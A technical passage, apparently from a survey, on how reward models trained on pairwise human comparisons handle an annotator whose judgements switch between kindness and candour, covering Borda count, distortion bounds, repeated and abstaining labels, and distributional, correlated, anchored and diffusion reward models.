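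The assumption of unrestricted scores is the least realistic of the three. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes a reward model as a function that computes a score from an embedding of the prompt and the answer. Such a model may be unable to raise one reply's score without raising the scores of replies with similar embeddings. If the embedding is fixed and the score is a weighted sum of its features, predicted and observed wins must balance for each feature but need not balance for each reply. Borda count then shows which way the data pull the scores but no longer guarantees their order. The "available answers" may also include replies to other prompts. A reward model is usually trained on few comparisons for any one prompt, so the blunt drafts that affect its scores for a letter about a novel might be blunt replies to other, similar requests.

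### When training agrees with expected utility

An alternative to Borda count is the reply's expected utility, its value averaged over frames. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a developer would get expected utility by asking for numerical values instead of choices and fitting them by least squares. An annotator who valued praise at 10 on kind days and 0 on candid days would push its score towards 6. They also prove that scores fitted to comparisons rank answers by expected utility if the differences between each answer's value in a particular context and its average value are independent across answers and all have the same distribution (and a mild technical condition holds). An answer with a higher average then has a better chance against every rival, so it also has a higher Borda count.

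This describes an annotator with settled values who misjudges each reply by a random amount, not one who switches frames. When the annotator who switches judges by kindness, the value of praise is 4 above its average, and when they judge by candour, it is 6 below. The value of gentle criticism never changes, so the two distributions differ. The values are also not independent, because the switch that lowers the value of praise raises that of the blunt verdict. Standard training is therefore best justified when an annotator's inconsistency is random noise that is independent across replies and has the same distribution for each.

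Unlike expected utility, Borda count ignores how extreme a value is beyond its effect on rank. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reply's Borda count equals its average percentile, where the percentile is its position among all the available replies within a frame. For three replies without ties, first place counts as 5/6, second as 1/2 and last as 1/6. Praise comes first under kindness and last under candour, so its Borda count is 0.6 × 5/6 + 0.4 × 1/6, or 0.567. Praise has a value of 10 under kindness, but its Borda count would be the same if that value were 1.1 or a million, because praise would still rank first.

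Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for poor students, but the few who need the grant benefit greatly from knowing about it. Borda count favours leaving the information out, even though including it has higher expected utility. An annotator could have a similar conflict. She might usually judge a reply about dieting by how encouraging it is, and only occasionally notice that it could seriously harm someone with an eating disorder. Her rare alarm would count only as a low ranking. However, shrinking extreme values also protects the model from a frame that exaggerates, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

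They also checked the theory by fitting scores to artificial choices among options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number, and the rest were worth either twice their number or nothing, with equal probability, so expected utility rose steadily across the range. The learned scores instead stayed close to Borda count, which by its definition falls from about 0.9 just below the threshold to about 0.45 just above it. An option on which two frames disagree sharply can therefore score far below a safe option with almost the same average value.

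The two standards still often agree. Shirali and colleagues relabelled a dataset of chatbot conversations to simulate three types of user, who wanted long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained in the standard way on the mixed labels agreed with the average of the three types in 89.6 per cent of test cases.

No method of fitting scores to comparisons can guarantee that answers are always ranked by expected utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two answers, a and b, and two equally likely contexts. Answer a is always worth 0. In one version of the example, b is worth 3 or −1 depending on the context, so it averages 1 and should rank above a. In the other, b is worth 1 or −3, so it averages −1 and should rank below a. Each answer wins half of the comparisons in both versions, so any method that always gives the same output for the same data must rank the answers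 incorrectly in at least one version.

If choices are noisy within each context, they partly reveal how strongly an annotator prefers one answer, because she will waver more when she values two answers almost equally. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that many repeated comparisons would reveal a person's utilities, up to a constant, if she had one fixed set and chose as the Bradley-Terry model describes. An annotator with two frames has two sets of utilities. Her choices vary because she wavers within each frame and because she switches between frames, and a developer who sees only the totals cannot separate these effects.

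Shirali and colleagues use this kind of noise to recover the average when every type of user labels each pair. They keep only the comparisons on which all types agree. In these comparisons, the odds in favour of an answer are the product of each type's odds, so the log-odds are the sum of each type's difference in value between the two answers. With such labels, the agreement in the length experiment rose from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent. A developer could try the same with one annotator by asking her to judge every pair under each frame. But in the novel example her choices within a frame contain no noise, and the frames agree only on gentle criticism against the blunt verdict, so filtering would discard every comparison that involves praise.

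### What carries over from groups to one person

Later researchers have largely accepted the theorem. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, cite it as an example of a loss function acting as a voting rule its designers didn't intend. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) repeats that even infinite data leads to the Borda ranking, and proposes using people's response times as extra information. But both works are about populations, and some of the conclusions about populations rely on assumptions that hold for voters but not for frames.

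Gölz and colleagues measure how badly a method can serve a population. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method delivers, in the worst case. Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and people choose by a Bradley-Terry model in which a parameter k sets how sharply they discriminate. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

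D = (k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

when there are many answers. Borda count, and hence standard training without the pull towards a reference policy, has a distortion of at most D². At k = 5, where someone picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99.3 per cent of the time, D is about 2.5 and D² about 6.4. So some of the loss is unavoidable, and Borda count may add to it.

When the policy may move only a limited distance from the reference policy, the worst case for standard training grows exponentially with k. The proof uses an answer that is common in the comparisons but very rare under the reference policy. The reward model fits that answer's comparisons well, which makes it less accurate on the two answers the policy actually has to choose between. The blunt verdict has a similar effect in the novel example. When the two answers in a pair are sampled in a correlated way,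 Gölz and colleagues find no bound that depends on k alone.

For one annotator, however, the size of the loss depends on how we compare her frames. On the original values, praise averages 6 and gentle criticism averages 1, so sending gentle criticism instead of praise is a sixfold loss. If we rescale each frame so that its worst reply is worth 0 and its best is worth 1, praise averages 0.6 and gentle criticism 0.46, and the loss is a factor of 1.3. If we multiply the original candour values by twenty, gentle criticism becomes the best reply and there is no loss. Her choices are identical in all three cases. The theorem shows that standard training fails to compute expected utility, but whether this harms her depends on a comparison between kindness and candour that she has not made.

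Shirali and colleagues argue that the average across types of user is the natural target, because weighting people unequally needs a strong justification. This is persuasive for people, but it doesn't extend to one annotator's frames, which don't need to be treated equally. The annotator also never endorsed how often each of her frames occurs. A developer who maximised the annotator's expected utility would build those frequencies into the reward, just as Borda count does.

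Strategic misreporting also applies only in part to a single annotator. Voters in a Borda election can gain by ranking a strong rival last, and Siththaranjan and colleagues infer that annotators may have an incentive to lie. Suppose that our annotator, whenever she judges by kindness, falsely reports that she prefers the blunt verdict to gentle criticism. The Borda count of gentle criticism drops from 0.633 to 0.433, and praise wins. In a group, someone who favours praise has a motive to do this. A frame has no motives, and an annotator who lied to help kindness win would have taken a side in her own conflict, at least for the moment.

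She could also cause the same reversal unintentionally. If she finds both critical replies equally unwelcome when she judges by kindness, and picks between them at random, gentle criticism falls to 0.533 and praise leads with 0.567. She would probably give the comparison between gentle criticism and the blunt verdict the least thought, but it determines whether gentle criticism or praise scores highest.

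Some remedies for groups also fail for one person unless a developer adapts them. Shirali and colleagues prove that nobody can learn the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons when there are at least two types of user and choice probabilities vary continuously with value. They improve on standard training by linking pairs of judgements from the same person, using the pairs to estimate how much values differ between people, and correcting the fit accordingly. With only one annotator, linking by person groups all her judgements together. If her frame changes independently from one judgement to the next, the linked pairs will look statistically unrelated, and the method will estimate no variation. It would have to link judgements that she made in the same frame.

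Asking the annotator to rank three or more replies at once could supply that link. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of three or more replies are necessary. Suppose that all three replies win exactly half of their comparisons with one another. The annotator might be alternating between the order praise, gentle criticism, blunt verdict and its reverse, with gentle criticism always in the middle. Or she might be alternating between the order gentle criticism, praise, blunt verdict and its reverse, with praise always in the middle. The pairwise win rates are the same in both cases, but a few complete rankings, each made within a single frame, would distinguish them.

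## What data would reveal a conflict inside one person?

A win rate of 60 per cent could equally reflect a conflict, a run of slips or indecision, so a developer looking for an annotator's conflict needs more from her than ordinary comparisons. Statisticians say that data identify a quantity if an unlimited supply of such data would leave only one possible value for it. In the workshop paper *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) worked out what ordinary comparisons identify about disagreement, and what a developer gains by repeating questions or letting people abstain. Their results concern disagreement between people, but much of the algebra also applies to one annotator's separate sessions.

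### Three quantities behind one win rate

Take a single comparison, warm praise against gentle criticism. Record a response as +1 if the annotator prefers praise, −1 if she prefers criticism, and 0 if she prefers neither, whether because she sees a tie, refuses or cannot decide. Saravanan and colleagues give each annotator a stable type z, which may reflect her values but also her reading of the instructions. An annotator of type z responds 0 with probability a(z), and her average response is m(z). Three quantities describe the population:

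- μ = E[m(z)], the average direction of preference;
- τ = Var[m(z)], the persistent disagreement between annotators;
- α = E[a(z)], the share of responses that pick neither reply.

τ measures how far the annotators' own averages lie apart. It leaves out any wavering by one annotator around her own average.

Most interfaces don't accept a 0, so in the model an annotator with no preference tosses a fair coin. The chance that a recorded choice is for praise is then (1 + μ)/2, which contains neither τ nor α.

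An even split, with μ = 0, could therefore come from any of three populations. Everyone might waver, picking praise at random half the time, which makes τ and α both zero. Half the annotators might always pick praise while the rest always pick criticism, which makes τ equal to 1. Or everyone might have no preference and toss a coin, which makes α equal to 1. Anonymous forced choices look the same in all three cases, however many the developer collects. A test that uses only these choices to tell two of the populations apart will be wrong at least half the time for at least one of them.

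Saravanan and colleagues also prove exactly which values of α and τ are possible for a given win rate. Given μ, α can take any value up to 1 − |μ|, and τ can then take any value up to 1 − α − μ². The 60 per cent win rate in the novel example gives μ = 0.2, so α could be as high as 0.8, or τ as high as 0.96 if α is 0.

It is optimistic to assume that undecided annotators choose as if by a fair coin. If half of the annotators are undecided and all pick praise out of politeness, while the other half split evenly, praise wins 75 per cent of the comparisons although μ is zero. When undecided people lean one way by an unknown amount, forced choices do not even identify μ.

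### What repeats and abstentions add

Now let each annotator judge the same pair twice, and assume that her two answers, Y₁ and Y₂, are independent once we fix her type. For an annotator of type z, the product Y₁Y₂ then averages m(z)². Over the whole population it averages E[m(z)²], which equals μ² + τ, so

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[Y₁Y₂] − μ² = τ.

The same result holds in terms of disagreement rates. Two answers of +1 or −1 differ with probability (1 − E[their product])/2. If the answers come from two different annotators, their product averages μ², so the rates are

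disagreement between annotators = (1 − μ²)/2,

disagreement within annotators = (1 − μ² − τ)/2,

and the first minus the second is τ/2. In the population where half always pick praise and half always pick criticism, two annotators disagree half the time and nobody disagrees with herself. The gap is one half, so τ is 1. Where everyone wavers, both rates are one half and τ is zero.

Repeats cannot distinguish wavering from hidden ties, because an annotator who settles a tie with a new coin toss each time also contradicts herself half the time. Letting people abstain separates the two cases. The share who abstain is α, and the share who pick praise minus the share who pick criticism is μ. Abstentions don't measure τ, however, so a developer who wants all three quantities needs both repeats and abstentions.

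Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data generated from the constructions in their proofs. They simulated a developer who asks for richer feedback if α is high, personalises the model if α is low and τ is high, and otherwise treats disagreement as noise. For each comparison the developer had 512 ordinary labels and up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 responses with an option to abstain. The developer reliably made the right decision only with both repeats and abstentions, and did little better than chance with ordinary labels alone. The simulations confirm the algebra, but they can't show whether real annotators meet its assumptions.

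### A conflicted annotator and a coin-flipper

The annotator in the novel example judges by kindness 60 per cent of the time and picks praise, and judges by candour the rest of the time and picks criticism. In this model she has a single type with m = 0.2. Someone with no view who picks praise at random 60 per cent of the time also has m = 0.2. If the first annotator's frame varies independently from one judgement to the next, both people contradict themselves on 48 per cent of repeats.

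If every annotator on a project had her conflict, disagreement between annotators would also be 48 per cent. Then τ would be zero, and the simulated developer would treat the conflict as noise. The theorem would still be correct, but the model treats all variation within a type as chance.

The proof does not require types to belong to different people, though. Saravanan and colleagues describe a type as any stable hidden source of variation, so a frame that lasts a whole session would qualify. Applying their identity to one person's sessions is an inference from their algebra, not a result they claim.

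Suppose that one annotator works in many sessions and judges the same pair twice in each. Let s be the frame that governs a session, and m(s) her average response under it. If her two answers are independent given s, and the frames of different sessions are independent draws from one distribution, then the same steps as before give

disagreement across sessions − disagreement within a session = τₛ/2,

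where τₛ is the variance of m(s) across sessions. The conflicted annotator disagrees with herself on 48 per cent of comparisons across sessions and never within one, so τₛ is 0.96. The random picker's rate is 48 per cent in both cases, so her τₛ is zero.

Strong frames could be detected with little data, because the random picker would agree with herself within every one of five sessions only 4 per cent of the time. Detecting weaker frames would take much more. If two frames are equally common and each leads the annotator to its favoured reply 80 per cent of the time, she contradicts herself on 50 per cent of comparisons across sessions and 32 per cent within them. A developer would need about 60 repeated pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The developer could spread these pairs over several comparisons that raise the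 same conflict.

This design would still miss an annotator who considers both values at once and cannot choose. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that a person forced to choose between options she finds incomparable may pick at random and later reverse her choice. She will then look irrational to a system that learns from her choices. Her choices could reverse as often within a session as across sessions, like those of someone with no view. The table shows how three annotators would differ if each picked praise half the time.

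| Annotator | Disagreement across sessions | Disagreement within a session | Response when she may abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | Picks a reply |
| Changes frame between sessions | 50% | 0% | Picks a reply |
| Weighs both frames and cannot decide | 50% | 50% | Abstains |

### Memory and other sources of error

The independence assumption is the weakest part of this extension, because people remember what they have just said. Suppose the random picker remembers and repeats her earlier answer half the time, and otherwise picks at random again. Her disagreement within a session falls from 48 to 24 per cent, and the developer infers a τₛ of 0.48 even though she has no frames.

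Memory between sessions has the opposite effect. If a conflicted annotator remembers last week's verdict and repeats it to be consistent, she disagrees with herself less across sessions, which makes the conflict harder to see. Repeats within a session need to be far enough apart for her to forget her answer but close enough for her to stay in the same frame, because a change of frame would also shrink the gap between her disagreement across sessions and within them.

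The developer can also use different comparisons that raise the same conflict. In one session the annotator might judge replies about the friend's chapter and then replies about another friend's wedding speech. The developer records +1 whenever she picks the kinder reply. The difference between disagreement across sessions and disagreement within a session is now half the covariance between m₁(s) and m₂(s), her average responses to the two comparisons. If one frame governs both judgements, she will tend to pick the kinder reply in both or in neither. She can't repeat a remembered answer, because the second question is new, although a wish to appear consistent could still link her choices. The developer must also guess correctly which comparisons share a frame, because an annotator who is torn about novels but always kind about speeches would show no covariance.

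A large τₛ shows that something stable within sessions affects her verdicts, but that could be tiredness or a different reading of the instructions. Saravanan and colleagues similarly warn that τ may reflect different evaluation rubrics instead of different values. A lasting change of mind can also produce a large τₛ, although the session dates would reveal it.

### Choosing a favourite from three

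*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) recommends showing people three replies and asking for their favourite, and calls the resulting data ternary preferences. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term for comparisons between two replies that allow a tie, which is closer to the option to abstain.

Chidambaram and colleagues assume that a person's reward for a reply is a weighted sum of its features, such as relevance or style, with weights β that vary between people. If half of the population has weights β and the other half has −β, every comparison between two replies splits evenly, just as it would if people chose at random. Choices among three replies can reveal the difference. For example, one group might score praise, gentle criticism and the blunt verdict at 3, 0 and −3, and the other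 group at −3, 0 and 3. If people choose by the logistic rule, then across both groups they pick gentle criticism about 5 per cent of the time and each of the other replies about 48 per cent. People choosing at random would pick each reply a third of the time.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that a single three-way choice from each of infinitely many people identifies the whole distribution of weights. The replies must vary enough in their features, and the weights must be independent of which replies people see. The distribution of weights must also satisfy a technical condition that most common distributions meet. The result relies on the logistic rule to separate a person's randomness from differences between people.

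They tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user made one choice. The researchers' method sorts users into groups and trains a policy for each group. With three-way choices, it predicted each opposed group's preferences with 58.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 51.5 and 55.0 per cent with pairs. Accuracy for the remaining group fell slightly, from 65.1 to 63.4 per cent. Training on the true groups, with more data, gave accuracies between 71 and 77 per cent. Three-way choices therefore helped where pairs were least informative, but closed only part of the gap to training on the true groups.

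Applying the theorem to one annotator means treating each of her choices as a draw from her frames instead of the population. This doesn't require asking her the same question twice, which avoids most of the problem of her remembering earlier answers. But her frame would have to be independent of the replies she sees, which is doubtful. The theorem also assumes unlimited choices, which is less realistic for one annotator than for a population.

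Chidambaram and colleagues separately prove that many varied pairwise comparisons can reveal one person's weights. The number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features. The proof also assumes a single set of weights, which an annotator with two frames does not have.

### What each method costs

A developer could combine several methods. The costs in the table are rough estimates from how each method works, not measured prices.

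| Method | Extra work | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats within and across sessions | One judgement per repeat, plus scheduling | Frames that last for a session | Memory, mood and changes of mind |
| Reworded prompts | One judgement per version, plus writing and checking | Whether stressing a value changes her verdict | New wording may change the question |
| A "cannot decide" option | Almost none | Conflicts she notices while judging | She may also use it for ties or when tired |
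| Ratings by criterion | One rating per criterion | Opposed verdicts in a single sitting | Someone must choose the criteria first |
| Written reasons | Perhaps minutes per judgement | Which frame governed a verdict | She may invent a reason afterwards |

The "cannot decide" option requires the least data. The sample size that Saravanan and colleagues prove sufficient is 16 times as large for repeated pairs as for responses with an option to abstain, because α can be observed directly but τ cannot. However, the option would not detect the conflict in an annotator who changes frame between sessions, since she feels sure of her verdict each time.

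Developers can train on these responses. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) replaces the usual two-outcome loss with one that adds ties as a third outcome, based on the Davidson model, in which ties are most likely when two replies have equal scores. Training on "cannot decide" as a tie would therefore push the two scores together, even if the annotator thinks one reply is very kind and the other very honest. Saravanan and colleagues show that a single button for ties and incomparable pairs identifies only their combined share, while separate buttons identify the share of each, provided annotators distinguish the two as intended.

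Ratings by criterion can reveal opposed verdicts even when the annotator's frame stays the same. Chidambaram and colleagues object that such ratings cost more than comparisons and require developers to fix the criteria before collecting data, although many influences on preferences are hard to anticipate. Opposed ratings also do not show that the annotator is conflicted. An annotator may rate praise high for kindness and low for candour, but have long since decided that kindness comes first with friends. Repeating the overall comparison would help identify such cases, because an annotator with a settled priority should give a consistent verdict.

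A developer can reword the prompt to shift the annotator's focus instead of waiting for it to change. She could remind the annotator, at random, either that criticism can hurt or that false praise can mislead, while keeping the facts about the friend the same. If the verdict reversed, that would show it depends on emphasis, though the reminder might also produce a verdict the annotator would never have reached unaided.

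Written reasons could help the developer group an annotator's judgements by frame. Collecting them for every comparison is expensive, but the developer could ask for them only when the annotator reverses herself. The developer could then show her both verdicts and ask whether she still defends each one and which should prevail. This tests directly for a conflict within one person. Because the questions could also prompt her to settle the conflict, the developer should record the date she was asked. Her earlier verdicts might no longer represent her view.

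## How does a distributional reward model represent the conflict?

A distributional reward model gives each answer a probability distribution over scores instead of a single score. In the novel example, warm praise should get a wide distribution, because the annotator scores it 10 under kindness and 0 under candour. Gentle criticism should get a narrow one, because she scores it the same under both frames. The method needs only ordinary comparisons, so a developer can use it without knowing which frame she used for a judgement, or even that she has frames.

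Siththaranjan and colleagues call their version distributional preference learning. They designed it for hidden context in general, so to use it for one annotator, we again have to treat her frames like the mixed standards in their data.

### A mean and a spread

The first version describes each answer by a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The reward model has two outputs for each answer, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. To predict a comparison, it treats the annotator as drawing one score for each answer and choosing the higher. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, with mean μ(a) − μ(b) and variance σ(a)² + σ(b)², so

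P(a preferred to b) = Φ( [μ(a) − μ(b)] / √[σ(a)² + σ(b)²] ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. The loss for a comparison that a won is −log of this probability.

Suppose that praise has a mean score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2, and gentle criticism has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference in means is 0.5 and the combined standard deviation is √4.25, or about 2.06. Their ratio is 0.24, so the model predicts that the annotator will choose praise 60 per cent of the time. A Bradley-Terry model could make the same prediction with a score gap of 0.41, but the distributional model also gives each answer's 1 per cent quantile, the score that the answer falls below one time in a hundred. This quantile is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations, or about −3.65 for praise and −0.66 for gentle criticism, so a developer who ranks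 by it puts gentle criticism first.

A single win rate can't show which of the two answers has the wide distribution, because the formula uses only their combined spread. The model learns this from an answer's record against several rivals. Against a weak draft with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5, gentle criticism wins 98 per cent of the time and praise only 83 per cent, even though praise has the higher mean. An answer with a wide distribution sometimes loses to poor rivals and sometimes beats good ones, so its win rate changes little from one rival to the next. The annotator's choices about the novel fit this pattern. Praise wins 60 per cent of the time against both gentle criticism and the blunt verdict, even though gentle criticism always beats the blunt verdict.

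### Probabilities on a grid

A bell curve has one peak, and an annotator with two frames may have two quite different values for an answer and none in between. The categorical version allows for this. The developer chooses n evenly spaced scores u₁ < u₂ < … < uₙ, and the model gives each answer a probability for every score. Siththaranjan and colleagues used ten scores from 0 to 1. The predicted chance that a beats b is

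P(a preferred to b) = Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | a) · p(uⱼ | b) · w(i, j),

where w(i, j) is 1 if uᵢ is higher than uⱼ, 0 if it is lower and ½ if they are equal. The loss is again −log of the winner's probability. To stabilise training, the researchers added a small bonus for distributions that spread their probability over many scores.

Leaving that bonus aside, this version can fit the novel example exactly, which no set of Bradley-Terry scores could do. In one such fit, praise has a 60 per cent chance of getting the top score and a 40 per cent chance of getting the bottom one. Gentle criticism always scores 0.56, and the blunt verdict always scores 0.33. Praise then beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, and gentle criticism always beats the blunt verdict.

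However, fitting the annotator's choices does not determine the mean scores. If gentle criticism moves to 0.89 and the blunt verdict to 0.78, every predicted choice stays the same. Praise keeps its mean score of 0.6, but goes from the highest mean of the three to the lowest. The comparisons fix the order of the scores but not the distances between them, and ranking replies by their means depends on those distances.

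### How much of the variation does the text explain?

Statisticians use r-squared for the share of variation that a model's inputs explain. Siththaranjan and colleagues define a version for distributional reward models:

r² = Var[μ(a)] / ( Var[μ(a)] + E[σ(a)²] ).

The first term in the denominator measures how much mean scores differ between answers, and the second is the average variance within each answer's score distribution. If the model's scores don't vary with hidden context, the second term is zero and r² is 1.

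They trained models on comparisons made for helpfulness, on comparisons made for harmlessness, and on both sets together without labels to tell them apart.

| Training data | r², mean-and-variance version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions r² was lowest when the data mixed the two standards, so it did detect the mixture. The researchers first had to strengthen the hidden context by having GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data using the opposite standard. In the original dataset, most harmlessness comparisons concerned prompts chosen to provoke harmful answers, so a model could tell from the prompt which standard applied. Similarly, if an annotator always judged business letters by candour and personal ones by kindness, a model could infer her frame from the text and r² would stay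 high. That would be the right result, because she would have no conflict about either kind of letter.

r² depends on how the frames compare as well as on the annotator, and the two versions give 0.89 and 0.63 for the same helpfulness data. In the novel example, r² is 0.45 with the original values. Multiplying the candour values by twenty lowers it to 0.07 without changing any of the annotator's choices. A single r² value therefore doesn't show how conflicted somebody is, though a fall in r² between two datasets is a reason to look for hidden context.

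### A spread without a unit

Multiplying every mean and standard deviation in the Gaussian model by ten changes neither its predictions nor its loss. Praise then has mean 10 and standard deviation 20, and gentle criticism has mean 5 and standard deviation 5, but the ratio inside Φ is still 0.24 and the prediction is still 60 per cent. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove this for any positive multiplier in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They also show that adding a constant to every mean leaves the predictions and loss unchanged.

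If one multiplier applies to every answer, r² and the order of the answers by any quantile stay the same, so uses that depend only on these still work. But a rule such as "ask a person whenever the standard deviation exceeds 3" has no fixed meaning, because retraining the model could change all the standard deviations without changing any prediction.

The problem is worse across prompts. Each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, so the data are consistent with a different multiplier for every prompt and can't be used to tell whether the annotator is more torn about the chapter than about a friend's wedding speech. In practice, one network scores the answers to both prompts and tends to put similar texts on similar scales, but her choices don't confirm that those scales are right.

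### Two answers in the same frame

A second limit comes from drawing the scores of two answers independently. Suppose the annotator is equally likely to judge by kindness or by candour, and answers A and B are two drafts of praise, with A slightly better written. A is worth 2 under kindness and 0 under candour, while B is worth 1 and −1. A is better by 1 under either frame, so she always chooses it.

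A distributional reward model with exactly these values for each answer instead predicts a 75 per cent chance that she prefers A. It pairs either value of A with either value of B, as if she could judge one answer by kindness and the other by candour. A wins three of the four pairings and loses only when its value is 0 and B's is 1.

If the developer trains on her comparisons, the model can correct this prediction only by separating the two distributions until they no longer overlap. But there may also be two drafts of criticism, one better written than the other. She prefers even the poorer praise to the better criticism when she judges by kindness, and even the poorer criticism to the better praise when she judges by candour. If the better draft of each kind always beats the poorer one, independent scores can allow one of these preferences but not both, so the model must mispredict some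 of her choices.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, study a model that drops the independence assumption. It draws the scores of all answers together from one normal distribution, with a correlation ρ for each pair. The variance of the difference between two scores is then

σ(a)² + σ(b)² − 2ρ · σ(a) · σ(b).

For the two drafts of praise, both standard deviations are 1 and ρ is 1, so this variance is zero and A always wins.

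Pairwise comparisons can't determine these correlations. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, with three or more answers, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations produce the same win rates. In the simplest case, all the means are equal, so every comparison splits evenly whatever the correlations are.

They also prove that choices of a favourite from three answers do identify the means and correlations, apart from an overall shift and scale. For example, an annotator might choose among two almost identical drafts of praise and one of criticism, whose scores all have the same mean and spread. If the three scores are independent, she picks each draft a third of the time. If the two praise scores rise and fall together and the criticism score is independent of both, she picks criticism about half the time and each praise draft about a quarter of the time.

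In this work, the researchers study differences between users and want to predict users' later choices from their past ones. For one annotator, a correlation would show that the same frame raises or lowers the scores of several answers at once, but not how many frames she has, because the joint distribution would still have a single peak.

### Fixing the scale with anchors

To give the spread a unit, Fang and colleagues add two questions about individual answers: whether the answer is better than a low threshold, and whether it is better than a high one. Together the responses sort answers into bad, normal and good. If τ₁ and τ₂ are the thresholds, the model predicts that an answer exceeds threshold k with probability

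qₖ = Φ( [μ − τₖ] / σ ).

This gives two equations for two unknowns. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84 per cent of judgements put praise above the low threshold and 50 per cent put it above the high one, the values inside Φ are 1 and 0. Raising the threshold by 2 lowers the value by 1, so σ is 2. The value at the high threshold is 0, so μ equals that threshold, 1. For gentle criticism, 99.9 per cent and 16 per cent give a mean and a standard deviation of about 0.5 each. These are the distributions from the first example. Multiplying their means and standard deviations by ten would now change the predicted percentages, so the data would rule it out.

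The proof assumes that the bad, normal and good labels come from the same varying judgements as the comparisons, but in the experiments they did not. The preference datasets lacked such labels, so the researchers created them by dividing the scores of another reward model, or of an AI judge, at two cutoffs. This procedure gives praise one label even when people are torn about it. The resulting spread may partly reflect how hard it is to predict the judge's label from the text.

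The researchers trained models on four datasets in which several people or AI judges had voted on each comparison. The plain Gaussian model did about as well as a Bradley-Terry model, and its means and standard deviations were strongly correlated. Anchors weakened that correlation and usually improved accuracy. After training on the HelpSteer3 dataset, accuracy on the RewardBench test was 79.4 per cent for Bradley-Terry, 78.7 for the plain Gaussian model and 83.8 for one anchored version. But after training on the MultiPref dataset, the same anchored version scored 58.2 per cent on a second test, against 59.3 for Bradley-Terry.

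The anchored models had information from a strong external judge that the models they were compared with lacked, which could explain much of the gain. In simulations, where the researchers knew the true distributions, the method recovered both the mean and the variance. The tests on real data measured accuracy and the quality of predicted probabilities, but not whether the predicted spread for an answer matched the spread of people's opinions about it. A developer modeling one annotator could stay closer to the theory by asking her to label the same replies bad, normal or good in several sessions.

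### More than one peak

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a reward model similar to the categorical version. It prompts a language model for a rating and uses the probabilities the language model assigns to the digits 1 to 9. The distribution for praise could therefore have one peak at 9 and another at 1, although the reward model still draws the ratings of two answers independently.

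The model's method of fixing the rating scale is less suited to conflict. Some answers in the training data are labelled bad, normal or good, and training shifts their probability towards ratings 1 to 3 for bad, 4 to 6 for normal and 7 to 9 for good. The annotator thinks praise is good when judged by kindness and bad when judged by candour, so its rating distribution should have two peaks. Any single label would pull both peaks towards one range, and "normal" would pull them towards the middle, where neither frame places the praise.

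In the main experiments, training with the quality labels reduced the 32-billion-parameter model's calibration error, a measure of the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 10.6 to 5.2 per cent. The labels also helped the model separate 100 answers that experts had picked as good from 100 they had picked as bad. This is evidence that the ratings reflect quality, but these experiments did not test whether a two-peaked distribution appears where people are divided.

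*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares its model with human disagreement. The model doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve or fall on a grid. In training, a program adds random noise to a recorded rating, and a small network learns to predict the noise from the noisy rating and a numerical summary of the prompt and answer. To score a new answer, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, which leaves one possible score. Repeating this 32 times produces 32 scores, which can form several clusters.

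The test used HelpSteer2-Disagreements, in which several people rated the same answer from 0 to 4. For 43 per cent of answers, the helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points, and 24 per cent received both low and high ratings. The researchers measured the distance between the model's distribution for each answer and the distribution of human ratings. As a baseline, they gave every answer the same distribution, based on how common each rating was overall.

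| Distance from human ratings | Helpfulness, diffusion model | Helpfulness, baseline | Correctness, diffusion model | Correctness, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 0.804 | 1.030 | 0.846 | 1.019 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.215 | 0.231 | 0.251 | 0.224 |
| L1 | 0.907 | 1.012 | 1.006 | 0.994 |

The Wasserstein distance is the average number of rating points that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The other two measures compare the probability of each rating and ignore how far apart the ratings are. For helpfulness, the diffusion model was closer than the baseline to the distribution of human ratings on all three measures. For correctness, it had a smaller Wasserstein distance, but the baseline did slightly better on the other two.

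The model also produced separate clusters more often when people disagreed. For helpfulness, it did so for 37.6 per cent of answers whose ratings spanned at most one point, 55.5 per cent of those whose ratings spanned two or more, and 63.2 per cent of those with both low and high ratings. But clusters are only weak evidence of disagreement. Together with the 43 per cent above, these figures imply that seeing clusters raises the chance of a spread of two or more points only from 43 to about 53 per cent. The ratings also came from different people, so testing whether clusters reflect one annotator's conflicts would require repeated ratings from her.

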